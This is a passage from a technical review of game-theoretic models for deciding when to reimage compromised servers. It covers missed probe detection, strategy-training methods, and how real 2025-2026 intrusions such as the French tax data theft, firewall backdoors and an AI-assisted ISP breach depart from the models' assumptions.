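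The assumption can be more misleading when a defender uses the game to estimate risk or decide how much to spend. The calculated loss is the most an attacker could cause, which may be much more than a typical attacker would. Researchers can instead model an attacker with limited information, but the model must then include nested beliefs again. *HSVI can solve zero-sum Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (Delage, Dibangoye and colleagues, 2022) presents the first HSVI-like method that provably gets within ε of the solution in finite time when neither player sees everything.

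### When the defender's model is wrong

A worst-case guarantee does not protect a defender that has misunderstood the attack. Hammar, Li and colleagues give the example of NotPetya, malware that spread worldwide in 2017. Its purpose was destruction, but researchers first took it for a version of the Petya ransomware, and many organisations responded as they would to ransomware. The misunderstanding delayed effective responses.

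Their method, Conjectural Online Learning, lets each player act on a conjecture, which is a probability distribution over possible models of the game. The correct model may be missing from the list altogether. In their main example, the hidden state is the number of compromised servers. The attacker can try to compromise another one or wait, and the defender can wait or recover all the servers at once, which interrupts service. At each step a player does the following:

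1. It uses the latest observations and Bayes' rule to update its conjecture about the infrastructure. The defender also updates a conjecture about how many steps ahead the attacker plans.
2. It uses rollout to simulate the next few steps under the updated conjecture and chooses the action with the best expected result.

Hammar and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the players' conjectures converge to the models that best fit the observations. The players then approach a variant of the Berk-Nash equilibrium, in which each acts optimally given its own conjecture, even if that conjecture is wrong. An ordinary equilibrium assumes that both players know the true game.

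The defender may become very confident in a model that fits poorly if the alternatives it considers fit even worse. Suppose it considers only two possibilities, one attack in ten steps or one in a hundred, when the true rate is one in twenty. If it starts with even odds and observes ten attacks in 200 steps, it will favour one in ten by about 137 to 1. More data will make the defender more certain, but no closer to the true rate. To notice the problem, it would have to compare the number of attacks with the number its favoured model predicts.

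Hammar and colleagues tested the method on a replica of a network with 64 servers, using ten types of intrusion. The method adapted when the network traffic changed and outperformed Snort, a widely used intrusion detection and prevention system, on measures including the share of attacks blocked and the number of client requests served. In simulations, it also converged faster than existing reinforcement learning methods.

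If the defender learns from the attacker's behaviour, the attacker can shape what the defender learns. With the same two possibilities, if the attacker strikes twice in the first 200 steps, the defender becomes almost certain that attacks are rare. If the attacker then strikes once every ten steps, a defender that weights all its observations equally needs about 100 more steps, and ten more attacks, before it again considers the two possibilities equally likely. Giving less weight to old observations would shorten this delay but make the defender's estimates less reliable when the attacker hasn't changed its behaviour.

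## How missed probes change the outcome between two strategic players

The exact methods for one-sided games can't solve the ten-server game, which has too many states and isn't zero-sum. Researchers have instead used simulation to study what happens when both players choose their strategies carefully.

### From simulations to a payoff table

Wellman, Nguyen and Wright (2019), in *Empirical Game-Theoretic Methods for Adaptive Cyber-Defense*, describe the approach, called empirical game-theoretic analysis, in four steps:

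1. Choose a limited set of strategies for each player.
2. Simulate every pairing many times, since chance affects each run.
3. Enter both players' average payoffs in a table.
4. Solve the table as an ordinary game by finding its equilibria, including those in mixed strategies.

If the solution suggests a promising new strategy, the researchers add it and repeat the process.

The table shows some of the payoffs that Eghtesad and colleagues simulated. Every four steps, the defender reimages either a random server or the one with the most observed probes. At each step, the attacker probes either a random server that it doesn't hold or the one it has probed most. The defender sees every probe, and the attacker's goal is disruption. Each cell lists the defender's payoff and then the attacker's, with a maximum of 100.

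| Attacker probes | Defender reimages a random server | Defender reimages the most-probed server |
|---|---|---|
| The most-probed server | 67.1 / 64.6 | 86.8 / 42.0 |
| A random server | 76.2 / 56.8 | 75.2 / 57.1 |

No cell is an equilibrium. If the defender reimages at random, the attacker should concentrate on one server. The defender should then reimage the most-probed server, which gives the attacker a reason to probe at random. Once the attacker does that, the defender does slightly better by reimaging at random again. In the only equilibrium, both players mix. The defender reimages at random 66% of the time, the attacker probes at random 95% of the time, and the defender gets 75.8.

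This result depends on the table having only two defender strategies. Probe-Count-or-Period, which also reimages servers that were probed and then received no further probes for a while, would give the defender a payoff of 89.7 against the same attacker. A defender that could use it would drop the other two.

### Strategies and settings

Prakash and Wellman built their table from these families of strategies:

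| Player | Strategy | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Uniform-Uncompromised | At set intervals, probe a random server that the attacker doesn't hold |
| Attacker | MaxProbe-Uncompromised | At set intervals, probe the server with the most probes among those it doesn't hold |
| Attacker | Control-Threshold | Probe in the same way, but only while holding less than a set share of the servers |
| Defender | Uniform | At set intervals, reimage a random online server |
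| Defender | MaxProbe | At set intervals, reimage the server with the most observed probes |
| Defender | Probe-Count-or-Period | Reimage a server after a set number of observed probes, or once a probed server has been quiet for a set time |
| Defender | Control-Threshold | Reimage when the estimated share of servers under the defender's control falls below a threshold |
| Defender | Control-Target | As Control-Threshold, but with a target share |
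| Both | No-Op | Never act |

Each family has adjustable numbers, such as the interval between actions, and each choice of numbers counts as a separate strategy. The 12 attacker strategies and 20 defender strategies make 240 pairings per game. No attacker probes a server it already holds, so the experiments don't cover decoys. The defenders act on the probes they observe and don't estimate how many they missed, although a defender can partly compensate by choosing a lower trigger.

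They varied the defender's aim (availability or confidentiality), the attacker's aim (control or disruption), the cost of a probe (low, medium or high) and the probe detection rate (1, 0.7, 0.5 or 0.2). They also varied the threshold θ, the share of servers a player needs before its payoff becomes substantial, which could be low, a majority or high. These choices make 144 different games, of which they analysed 43:

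- 18 games had a defender that wants availability and sees every probe.
- 18 had the same kind of defender with imperfect detection, all at the medium probe cost.
- Seven had a defender that wants confidentiality.

### When the defender sees every probe

Most of the games had several equilibria, which Prakash and Wellman sorted into four kinds:

- In maximal defence, the defender's reimaging is so aggressive that the attacker doesn't try.
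- In maximal attack, the attacker probes aggressively and the defender gives up, or reimages too rarely or ineffectively to matter.
- In sharing, both sides act moderately and both largely achieve their aims.
- In fighting, both sides act vigorously and neither gets a satisfactory result.

When a defender that wants availability had perfect detection, maximal defence occurred in every game against an attacker that wants control. An attacker that wants disruption is harder to deter because reimaging itself takes servers offline. Against this attacker, maximal defence occurred only if probes were expensive or the threshold was high.

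The threshold also affects whether the players can share the servers. With the curve that Eghtesad and colleagues use, holding half of the servers is worth 82 points per step if θ = 0.2, 50 if θ = 0.5 and 18 if θ = 0.8. An even split therefore nearly satisfies both players when the threshold is low but gives them very little when it is high. Prakash and Wellman found that the players shared the servers in some low-threshold games but fought over them in every high-threshold game where the attacker wanted control.

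High-threshold games had both maximal-defence and maximal-attack equilibria. The same defender, with the same sensors, could deter the attacker completely or lose almost everything, depending on which equilibrium the players reached. Perfect detection makes deterrence possible in these games but doesn't guarantee it.

### When some probes go unseen

Missed probes removed maximal defence from every game in which a player needs at least a majority of the servers. The table compares the two sets of results for defenders that want availability.

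| Threshold | Attacker's aim | Perfect detection | d = 0.7, 0.5 or 0.2, medium probe cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Control | Maximal defence; sharing in some games | Mostly sharing |
| Low | Disruption | Sharing possible; maximal defence if probes are expensive | Mostly sharing |
| Majority | Control | Maximal defence; also maximal attack if probes are cheap | Only maximal attack or fighting |
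| Majority | Disruption | Maximal defence only if probes are expensive | Only maximal attack or fighting |
| High | Control | Maximal defence, maximal attack and fighting | Only maximal attack or fighting |
| High | Disruption | Maximal defence and maximal attack | Only maximal attack or fighting |

The fairest comparison is at the medium probe cost, where the games differ only in detection. With perfect detection, deterrence was an equilibrium in three of the four games with a majority or high threshold, all except the majority game against an attacker that wants disruption. At d = 0.7, deterrence was no longer an equilibrium in any of them.

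In these games, a sensor that catches seven probes in ten supported deterrence no better than one that catches two in ten. Prakash and Wellman tested no rate between 0.7 and 1, so it isn't clear how good a sensor has to be to improve deterrence. An earlier study of six versions of the game, *Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis of an Adaptive Cyber-Defense Scenario (Preliminary Report)*, concluded that reliable probe detection helps a defender deter attacks effectively.

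### Why missed probes weaken the threat

Every reimage hurts a defender that wants availability, so if the attacker never attacks, the defender gains by dropping any reimages it makes without an alert. An equilibrium in which the attacker stays idle therefore needs a defence that involves no reimaging until an attack comes, such as reimaging a server as soon as the defender notices a probe. With perfect detection, this rule prevents an attacker from ever keeping a server.

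When the defender can miss probes, the attacker sometimes captures a server before the defender notices any. For a fresh server and a learning constant of 0.05, the chance of this is 2.8% when the detection probability d is 0.7, 7.8% when it is 0.5 and 34% when it is 0.2. The attacker then stops probing, so a defender that waits for an alert never takes the server back. Probe-Count-or-Period doesn't solve this, because it responds to a lack of probes only on servers where the defender has already noticed at least one.

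Even a 2.8% chance can make an attack worthwhile. With the payoff settings of Eghtesad and colleagues, an attacker that wants control gains 10.9 points per step from its first server. If all 1,000 steps count equally, a single attempt on a fresh server gains about 300 points on average. The attempt takes fewer than 2.5 probes on average, including one that finds the server offline. Each probe loses the attacker 20 points on this scale, not 0.2 as stated earlier, because the rules deduct 0.2 from a payoff with a maximum of 1 per step. On average, the attacker therefore loses less than 50 points on probes to gain about 300.

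The higher cost of probes also changes two earlier conclusions. An attacker that wants control needs about ten steps to make up for the 5.6 probes it used on its first server, but about a hundred steps for the tenth, so it may well do better to stop before it holds every server. Decoys also become harder to justify. An attacker with five servers loses 8.7 points per step if it drops to four, so a decoy is worthwhile only if it preserves a server for more than two extra steps.

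The defender could restore deterrence by adding blind reimages. At d = 0.7, an attacker facing a defender that responds to every alert needs about 50 probes per unseen capture, and would have to keep the server for at least 80 steps to make those probes worthwhile. If the defender also reimaged every server once every 80 steps, attacking would no longer be worthwhile, and each server would be offline about 9% of the time. But as in FlipIt, the schedule deters attacks only if the defender can commit to it, which the players in Prakash and Wellman's game can't do.

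A defender that cares only about confidentiality doesn't need to detect probes. It loses nothing by taking a healthy server offline, so it has no reason to stop reimaging when the attacker is idle. Prakash and Wellman found maximal defence in all seven games with such a defender. This leaves the servers of little use to anyone, however, which may suit an attacker that wants disruption. When Eghtesad and colleagues paired these two players, the defender got about 98 points and the attacker between 65 and 79, compared with 27 for the attacker if neither player acts.

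### Training strategies instead of writing them

Prakash and Wellman's equilibria may not survive cleverer strategies than the ones they tried. Eghtesad and colleagues search for such strategies with a method called double oracle:

1. Start with a few hand-written strategies and find an equilibrium among them.
2. Keep the defender's equilibrium mixture fixed and train a new attacker strategy against it.
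3. Add the new strategy, find the equilibrium again, and train a new defender strategy against the attacker's mixture.
4. Repeat until neither player's training produces an improvement.

If the number of possible strategies is finite and each new strategy is an exact best response, the process always reaches an equilibrium of the full game. Exact best responses cannot be computed here, so Eghtesad and colleagues train a small neural network by trial and error to estimate the future payoff of each action. With these approximate responses, the process is no longer guaranteed to reach an equilibrium. When training stops finding improvements, the players may be at an equilibrium, or the training may have missed a better strategy.

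The network takes the defender's short record of each server as input instead of the whole history. The time since the last observed probe lets the network treat a lack of observed probes as a warning. The time since the last reimage should matter more when the sensors miss probes, because a server without alerts becomes less trustworthy the longer it has been online.

Training also has to give enough weight to future payoffs. Reimaging a server takes it out of service for seven steps before the defender sees any benefit. With a discount factor of 0.9, those seven steps account for 52% of the total value of a constant future payoff, and Eghtesad and colleagues warn that never acting may then be the best strategy. They use 0.99, which lowers the share to 7% but makes training harder.

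The next table shows the defender's payoff when the attacker wants disruption and the defender sees every probe. The trained defender is the mixture of strategies that the process produced.

| Attacker | Never reimage | Random server | Most-probed server | Probe-Count-or-Period | Trained defender |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never probes | 98.2 | 95.8 | 98.2 | 98.2 | 97.5 |
| Probes the most-probed server | 47.7 | 67.1 | 86.8 | 93.0 | 87.8 |
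| Probes a random server | 46.7 | 76.2 | 75.2 | 89.5 | 88.2 |
| Stops at half of the servers | 86.0 | 81.3 | 80.1 | 88.8 | 87.9 |

Probe-Count-or-Period did better than the trained defender against every hand-written attacker. That comparison is a little unfair, because the trained defender was trained against the attacker's equilibrium mixture and not against these hand-written rules. Against the trained attacker, the trained defender scored 92.4 and Probe-Count-or-Period scored 91.3, a gap smaller than the difference between some repeated runs of the same game.

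Training hardly changed the outcome of this game, either. Among the strategies in the table and the four hand-written attackers, Probe-Count-or-Period against the attacker that stops at half was already close to an equilibrium. The defender scored 88.8 points and the attacker 46.4. After training, one run ended at 88.7 and 46.5. With perfect detection, a simple rule that treats both probes and silence as warnings seems to get the defender most of the points available in this game.

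### Deterrence among trained players

Eghtesad and colleagues also trained attackers rewarded for control against defenders rewarded for availability. The attacker is fully deterred if both players' payoffs are the same as when neither ever acts.

| Threshold θ | Cost of a probe, in points | Defender's payoff | Attacker's payoff | Fully deterred? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5 | 92.1 | 35.1 | No |
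| 0.2 | 10 | 90.8 | 30.9 | No |
| 0.2 | 20 | 98.2 | 26.9 | Yes |
| 0.5 | 5 | 77.3 | 9.0 | No |
| 0.5 | 10 | 92.4 | 7.6 | Yes |
| 0.8 | 5 | 73.1 | 1.8 | Yes |
| 0.8 | 10 | 73.1 | 1.8 | Yes |

At θ = 0.5, a slight increase in the cost of a probe can help the defender greatly if it is enough to drive the attacker away. When a probe costs 5 points, the attacker gains only 1.4 points by attacking, but the defender loses 15.

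Prakash and Wellman found a maximal-defence equilibrium in every game of this type, whereas the trained players reached full deterrence in four of these seven games. The trained attackers may have found profitable attacks that the hand-written ones lacked. Or deterrence may still be an equilibrium in the other three games, but the process reached a different one, since it returns only one per run.

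To test whether the starting point matters, Eghtesad and colleagues repeated the process for an attacker that wants disruption, starting with players that never act. The defender's payoff ended between 88.9 and 90.2, compared with 87.3 to 88.7 when they started with the hand-written strategies. This suggests that the starting point matters little in that game, but the game has a low threshold. The high-threshold games, in which Prakash and Wellman found both complete deterrence and overwhelming attack, would be a harder test.

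Always training against the current equilibrium may also leave important strategies undiscovered. Wellman and colleagues point out that the best response to that equilibrium is generally not the best strategy to add. It is optimized only against opponents in the equilibrium and may be too similar to strategies already in the table.

All the reported results have a miss rate of zero, so they don't show whether a trained defender could restore deterrence at d = 0.7. The defender's memory would help it become suspicious of a server that has been online for a long time without an alert. But if the attacker stayed idle, the defender would still gain by not acting on that suspicion.

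*CyGym* (Lanier and Vorobeychik, 2025) uses a similar training process on a more detailed simulator, with realistic network layouts and software vulnerabilities, including zero-day exploits (attacks on flaws the defender doesn't yet know about). It applies the simulator to the Volt Typhoon intrusion campaign. Results from such a simulator should be easier to relate to a particular network but harder to generalise, which Wellman and colleagues describe as a common limitation of simulated games. In an earlier study of 41 versions of a game about defending against traffic floods, the best strategies varied considerably with the conditions.

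### Learning when to reimage one server

Datar and Dujardin account for missed probes in the defender's belief that the server is compromised. In their single-server game, control is worth 1 per step, and they argue that both players should base their actions on thresholds in this belief. The attacker stops probing once the belief is too high, because a reimage would then probably wipe out anything it gained. This strategy requires the attacker to know the defender's belief, and therefore which of its probes the defender noticed.

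Training is much simpler than with a neural network because each player has only a threshold to learn. The method holds one player's threshold fixed and adjusts the other's in small steps that raise that player's expected payoff, then swaps the players and repeats until neither threshold changes. A sharp threshold gives the method no gradient to follow, so Datar and Dujardin replace it with a steep S-shaped curve, which means a player near its threshold acts only some of the time.

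They report how the equilibrium changes as the cost of a reimage rises from 0.1 to 1:

- If a probe costs 0.01, the defender waits for stronger evidence as reimaging becomes more expensive, but the attacker's threshold stays the same.
- If a probe costs 0.05, the attacker never probes while reimaging is very cheap. Both thresholds then rise with the cost of reimaging.
- If a probe costs 0.1, the attacker stays away over a wider range of reimaging costs.

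Deterrence here requires that reimaging lower the defender's payoff only a little and that each probe lower the attacker's payoff a lot, which is consistent with the results for FlipIt. Datar and Dujardin don't vary the sensors' miss rate, so their results don't show how low it must be for deterrence to work.

The printed formulas also update the defender's belief incorrectly. Suppose the defender thinks there is a 30% chance that a server is compromised and then notices a probe. With a learning constant of 0.05, the formula raises that belief to 33%. But this attacker has no reason to probe a server it already controls, so the correct belief is the chance that the latest probe succeeded, which is always 4.9% in this model.

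For a step without an alert, the printed formula uses the detection rate where the miss rate belongs, so a sensor that catches 70% of probes is treated as catching 30%. It also omits that an attacker stops probing after a success. Under these formulas, the defender's belief that the server is compromised can only rise between reimages, whatever the defender observes. If the simulations used the formulas as printed, the learned defender works much like a timer that alerts can speed up or slow down, and its thresholds may not carry over to a defender that updates its beliefs correctly.

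## How far real intrusions match the models

The ten-server game assumes that the defender notices a fixed share of probes, that a reimage always removes the attacker, and that holding one server doesn't help the attacker capture another. It also assumes that the defender loses little by waiting a few steps for more evidence. Each of these assumptions failed in at least some intrusions from 2025 and 2026, and a few of these failures mean the defender should do the opposite of what works in the game.

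### How long intruders go unnoticed

Mandiant, a Google-owned firm that investigates break-ins, publishes yearly figures on dwell time, the time between an intrusion and its discovery. According to its *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), the median in its 2025 investigations was 14 days, up from 11 in 2024. The median was 122 days for espionage and for North Koreans working undercover as IT staff.

If discovery were equally likely every day, a median of 14 days would mean a 4.8% chance per day, and a median of 122 days a 0.6% chance. The sensor in the earlier examples flags 90% of compromised servers at each step. At Mandiant's overall rate of 4.8% per day, a step would have to last more than six weeks for the defender to detect the same share.

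The same investigations show who noticed first.

| Who first revealed the intrusion | All cases | Ransomware cases |
|---|---|---|
| The organisation itself | 52% | 41% |
| An outside party | 34% | 15% |
| The attacker | 14% | 44% |

Ransomware attackers reveal themselves because they want to be paid, so a short dwell time in these cases may reflect the attacker's schedule more than the quality of the defender's sensors. In the ten-server game, the attacker never announces itself. According to a summary on longform.social, intrusions that outsiders reported had lasted a median of 25 days, compared with nine for those the organisation detected itself.

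All of these figures leave out intrusions that nobody has discovered. Suppose attackers break into 1,000 organisations, only 600 of the intrusions are ever discovered, and the published median time to discovery for those 600 is 14 days. It would take about 36 days for half of all 1,000 intrusions to be discovered, if each of the 600 has the same chance of discovery on every day it remains undiscovered. If fewer than half are ever discovered, the typical intrusion lasts until the attacker chooses to leave.

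Better detection can raise the published median dwell time, because defenders start to find old intrusions that they used to miss. Mandiant links the rise from 11 to 14 days largely to espionage and North Korean cases, and over the same year the share of intrusions that organisations found themselves rose from 43% to 52%. The sample also underrepresents short intrusions, since an organisation that stops an intruder within the hour has little reason to call Mandiant.

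A defender also cannot estimate its probe detection rate d from these figures, because they count discovered intrusions rather than noticed probes. It needs staged attacks to estimate d, and Mandiant recommends running these regularly and timing how long the security team takes to detect and respond.

Long dwell times are also a problem for a defender that keeps only its latest belief about each server. That belief is enough as long as the defender's understanding of its sensors stays the same. But when researchers publish the traces of a newly discovered backdoor, the defender has to reinterpret old records, which it may have deleted. Intrusions with one such backdoor, BRICKSTORM, lasted 393 days on average, while many organisations keep logs for 90 days.

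These figures strengthen the case for some blind reimaging. Reimaging only after an alert does nothing about an intruder who triggers none, but monthly reimaging, if it worked, would limit an intruder who arrived at a random time to about 15 days on average.

### A theft that two agencies missed

On 12 August 2026 an attacker using the name Zerobytes announced on an online forum that it had stolen data from the French tax administration, the DGFIP. *Rapport d’incident* (2026), by France's national cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, dates the theft to seven weeks earlier. The theft affected almost 353,000 individuals and 252,000 businesses and self-employed people. The attacker had explored the administration's systems for weeks beforehand, and The Hacker News' *French Tax Data Theft Using Stolen Staff Passwords Went Undetected* (2026) places the first suspicious logins in early May. Measured from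 those logins, the dwell time was about three months.

The attacker had several dozen staff passwords, which malware had probably copied from computers that the DGFIP didn't manage. Investigators found no sign of password guessing. A rule that reimages a server at the third probe would therefore have had no failed probes to count, apart from any logins with expired passwords.

The security team reset the password of one stolen account, which the attacker had used for sessions on 23 and 24 June, and checked what the account had done on one portal. The attacker had taken the data through a different portal, which the team didn't monitor. Repeating the check would have missed the theft again, as in Pham and Cid's model of a check that overlooks a compromise however often the defender runs it.

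ANSSI missed the theft as well. Its sensors monitored only traffic entering and leaving the network that connects French ministries, and it had no access to the applications' logs. Comparing the two agencies' alerts to estimate how many attacks they had missed would not have helped, because neither agency had an alert for this one.

There were weak signals, including logins at night, unusual volumes of data and connections from addresses known to be malicious, but no system combined them. This supports the models in which the defender keeps a running estimate of the probability of an attack. If four independent signals are each five times as likely during an attack as at other times, together they raise that estimate from 1% to 86%.

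Reimaging servers would not have helped, because the attacker logged in like any member of staff. The nearest equivalent is a password reset, and each reset removed only one of the attacker's dozens of ways in. ANSSI notes that the delay between the theft of a password and its reset is hard to shorten and gives an attacker enough time to start copying data. After the announcement, the DGFIP cut off staff and partners from the portal the attacker had used, which disrupted its own services and those of its partners. In the models, the defender loses only one server's downtime, far less than in a recovery like this one.

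One day after the first announcement, the same attacker claimed a second theft, of land-registry data. The attacker had taken the data between 27 July and 8 August through a private land surveyor's compromised computer, and both agencies had also missed this theft.

### Resets that leave the attacker in place

In FlipIt and the ten-server game, reimaging always works, but Collins and colleagues let a cleaning fail with some probability. The best-documented real failures involve network appliances, such as firewalls and the gateways staff use to connect from home.

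In April 2026 CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, and its British counterpart described FIRESTARTER, a backdoor on Cisco firewalls that survives software updates. Cisco explains that the attackers' foothold sits in the base operating system underneath the firewall software, so it remained when customers installed the September 2025 updates that fixed the vulnerability the attackers had used. SecurityWeek reports that at least one federal agency was still compromised after updating, and that CISA ordered agencies to hard-reset their devices by 30 April 2026.

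An earlier dispute shows that a defender can be unsure whether its own remedy works. CISA's *Threat Actors Exploit Multiple Vulnerabilities in Ivanti Connect Secure* (2024) warned that an attacker might keep full control of an Ivanti gateway after a factory reset, as CISA had done in a laboratory. Ivanti replied that the technique doesn't work on devices in use and that it had seen no attacker succeed with it. Even so, if customers had not yet reset a virtual gateway, Ivanti told them to install a new build instead of doing a factory reset.

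An update or factory reset relies partly on software already on the device, while the reimage in the models restores a server from a separate clean copy. These cases therefore don't show that a full reimage fails equally often. But attackers can also compromise the software beneath an ordinary server. Mandiant describes backdoors in hypervisors, the software that runs virtual machines, which routinely survive reboots and standard clean-ups. This weakens the advice of Bowers and colleagues to use virtual machines because they are quick to restore, since an attacker who controls the hypervisor can still access a fresh virtual machine. Ransomware groups also delete backups, which may leave the defender with no clean copy to restore.

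A failed reimage matters more if the next one is likely to fail too. In the FlipIt example with a reimage every two time units and an attack every ten, the attacker holds the server 10% of the time. If each reimage has an independent 80% chance of working, that share rises to about 15%, and the defender's benefit falls from 0.80 to 0.75. If instead one takeover in five installs malware that survives every reimage of this kind, the defender loses the server for good after about 50 time units on average, and every later reimage is wasted.

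The defender should also stop resetting its estimated probability of compromise to zero after a reimage. If the estimate was 50% and one reimage in five fails, it should be 10% afterwards. That is close to the 12% threshold for reimaging again under the simplest rule in the ten-server game. If failures tend to repeat, a second identical reimage is less likely to work, and the defender should use a more thorough method, such as replacing the device.

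### Checks on a machine the attacker controls

Checking a device before reimaging it can also miss a compromise. Ivanti supplies a tool that looks for altered files on its gateways, but CISA found while responding to several incidents that the tool had failed to detect the compromise. RESURGE, a later piece of malware for the same gateways, can manipulate such checks, according to CISA (2025). It also survives reboots and tampers with the software that starts the device.

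CISA examined samples from a critical infrastructure provider and found that the RESURGE malware can lie dormant until the attacker contacts it, Cybersecurity Dive reports. AHA's *CISA report updates findings on RESURGE malware attacks* (2026), a notice to American hospitals, adds that this dormancy lets the malware evade routine scans and monitoring.

In the models, a check's sensitivity s is fixed, but an attacker who controls a server can lower s if the check runs on that server. Suppose the defender thinks a server has a 30% chance of being compromised, and a check with s = 0.9 and no false alarms finds nothing. The defender's belief should fall to 4%, and it can leave the server alone. If attackers manage to rig the check on half of the servers they hold, s drops to 0.45 and the belief falls only to 19%, which is above the 12% threshold, so a reimage is justified despite the clean result.

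When a low-effort check depends on the suspect machine, this reverses the advice to prefer that check over a blind reimage. A check from outside, such as monitoring the machine's network traffic, is harder for an attacker to manipulate, but it may find nothing while the malware is dormant.

### Stolen passwords and a freshly restored server

A reimage in the ten-server game also erases the attacker's progress, so the next probe succeeds only 4.9% of the time. But real attackers often take passwords and keys with them. CISA found that attackers had collected passwords stored on the Ivanti gateways and used them to move further into victims' networks, in some cases gaining control of every account. It advised defenders to assume that attackers had every password stored on an affected gateway.

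If the restored server accepts the same passwords, the attacker's next attempt will probably succeed. A restored server then stays clean for about ten steps instead of 56 against the attacker that spreads its probes over all ten servers, and the simplest threshold for reimaging rises from 12% to 70%. An attacker that goes straight back to the server it just lost retakes it after one step. Reimaging is never worthwhile against that attacker, even when the defender is certain of the compromise, because it takes seven steps and gains only one clean step.

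Restoring a server from a copy with the original flaw has much the same effect. Installing a patch at the same time would help, but the patch may not exist yet. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) estimates that attackers now start exploiting a flaw an average of seven days before its patch appears.

Before the server comes back online, the defender has to change every password and key that the attacker could have read. This turns what Jones and colleagues call a "take", which only recovers the server, into a "morph", which also sets back the attacker's knowledge. They found morphs worth their extra cost only if the next attack then takes much longer. An attacker with a working password needs almost no time to get back in, so stolen credentials strengthen the case for morphs and are a reason against reimaging alone.

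### Seven minutes to the customer records

Maniath and Jasmin (2026) of Microsoft describe an attack on an unnamed internet provider in *Threat actors use AI-assisted framework to target Linux systems*, and The Hacker News' *Microsoft Details AI-Assisted ISP Attack That Compromised Three Peer Servers* (2026) gives the sequence. The attacker entered through a web application, found a database login, and was querying subscribers' names, addresses and phone numbers about seven minutes after its first recovered command. Within 13 minutes it had placed web shells, small programs that run an attacker's commands through a web page, on three more servers. It did much of this in parallel.

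The compromised machines communicated with a console for CyberStrikeAI, an AI platform built for authorised security testing. Microsoft couldn't determine how the operator and the AI divided the work. ThreatRoundup's *AI-Assisted Intruders Hit an ISP’s Subscriber Data in Seven Minutes* (2026) adds that Microsoft saw similar habits in seven other intrusions, though it couldn't link them to the same tool or operator.

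Such speed also has causes other than AI. One criminal group often breaks in and passes the access to another, which may install ransomware. Mandiant found that the median time to this hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, mainly because the first group now installs the second group's tools during the break-in. Mandiant doesn't regard 2025 as a year in which AI directly caused breaches. THE Journal's *Fast-Moving Ransomware, Router-Based Espionage Threats Target Education and Small-Office Organizations* (2026) reports that a group called Storm-1175 encrypted some victims' files within 24 hours of getting in.

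The attack on the provider fits well with the ten-server game's assumption that failed attempts improve later ones. When a login or connection failed, the attacker used the result to change the account, port or route and tried again. The attempts came within minutes of each other, which corresponds to a high learning constant and very short steps.

The game's assumption that every step of control is worth the same fits less well. Once a thief has copied the subscriber records, recovering the server doesn't get them back. If a theft takes seven minutes and begins at a random time, reimaging the server every hour interrupts it 12% of the time, and reimaging it every day interrupts it 0.5% of the time. A blind schedule that limits a spy to two weeks therefore gives almost no protection against a quick theft.

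Policies that wait for evidence can still work if both the evidence and the response arrive within minutes. TOLERANCE, Hammar and Stadler's system, reimaged a compromised server after an average of 1.4 steps of 60 seconds each, well within the seven minutes, but the tests used noisy intrusions and automatic responses. If a defender waits for an analyst to review a third alert, the attacker may already have the data by the time the defender acts.

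When a server holds data worth stealing, the attacker's speed thus reverses the advice to wait for one more signal. It favours an early reset, before the attack has succeeded, as in Kreidl's model. Kutscher similarly advises organisations to treat routine malware alerts as high priority and to act before the attacker starts working by hand.

But most alerts don't come from compromised servers, so reimaging at every alert would be too disruptive. A defender can start with a milder response, such as cutting the server off from the network for ten minutes while it investigates. If a theft is as bad as a day of downtime and isolation would stop it, isolating the server is worthwhile whenever the defender's belief that it is compromised exceeds 0.7%. A single alert from the earlier sensor raised that belief to 15%. Over 100 such alerts, the defender would isolate 85 clean servers and lose 1,000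 minutes of service in total, but would avoid harm equal to 15 days of downtime.

An attacker that wants disruption could exploit this policy by setting off alerts on purpose. The defender then needs to limit how many servers it isolates at once, which gives a thief a chance to act while other servers use up the limit.

### When one server opens the others

The attacker that broke into the provider's servers used what it gained on one server to attack others. It used credentials from the first server to read a database on another, and after finding a weak upload function, it placed web shells on several servers in the same way.

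In the ten-server game, an attacker with one probe per step needs about 56 steps to capture every server from an idle defender. If whatever works on the first server also works on the rest, the attacker needs only about 15 steps: 5.6 probes for the first server and one for each of the others. The defender then has about nine steps after the first capture to save the other servers, instead of about 50.

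Attackers also spread through the tools administrators use to manage servers. Microsoft's incident responders joined one case on day 123 of the intrusion and found no exploits and no new malware, according to Expert Insights' *Trusted IT Tools Were All Attackers Needed* (2026). The attackers had come in through an IT services provider. VPN Central's *Microsoft Warns Attackers Abused HPE Operations Agent in 123-Day Intrusion* reports that they used the victim's management software to run scripts, began intercepting passwords between days 9 and 14, and set up web shells between days 24 and 32. In another case Microsoft describes, attackers took credentials from a vulnerable application and used them to attack Active Directory, which many organisations use to manage accounts and permissions.

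The attacker in the French tax theft moved between organisations in the same way, reaching the DGFIP's applications from compromised systems at the education ministry. The Hacker News reports that investigators found many attempts to move into other government bodies.

These connections strengthen the case for models that track servers jointly, such as those of Collins and colleagues, because a compromise on one server should raise suspicion about every server that shares its passwords or management tools. A defender that revises its estimate only for the server with the alert will underestimate the risk to the others.

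The advice to stagger reimages to protect availability is reversed when one compromised server lets the attacker return to all the others, because the attacker can retake each server as it comes back. This resembles the version of FlipThem in which the attacker needs only one resource and the defender does best to recover everything together. In practice, the defender has to replace the shared passwords and restore the affected servers in one operation, causing an outage that the defender in the ten-server game would try hard to avoid. If the attacker also controls the management software, the defender needs another way to restore the servers.

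A defender can reduce this dependence before an attack. Mandiant recommends removing hypervisors and backup systems from the accounts system that the rest of the organisation uses, and keeping a separate environment for cleaning and testing restored servers. On a network divided this way, the defender can again treat a compromise in one part as local and reimage only that part.
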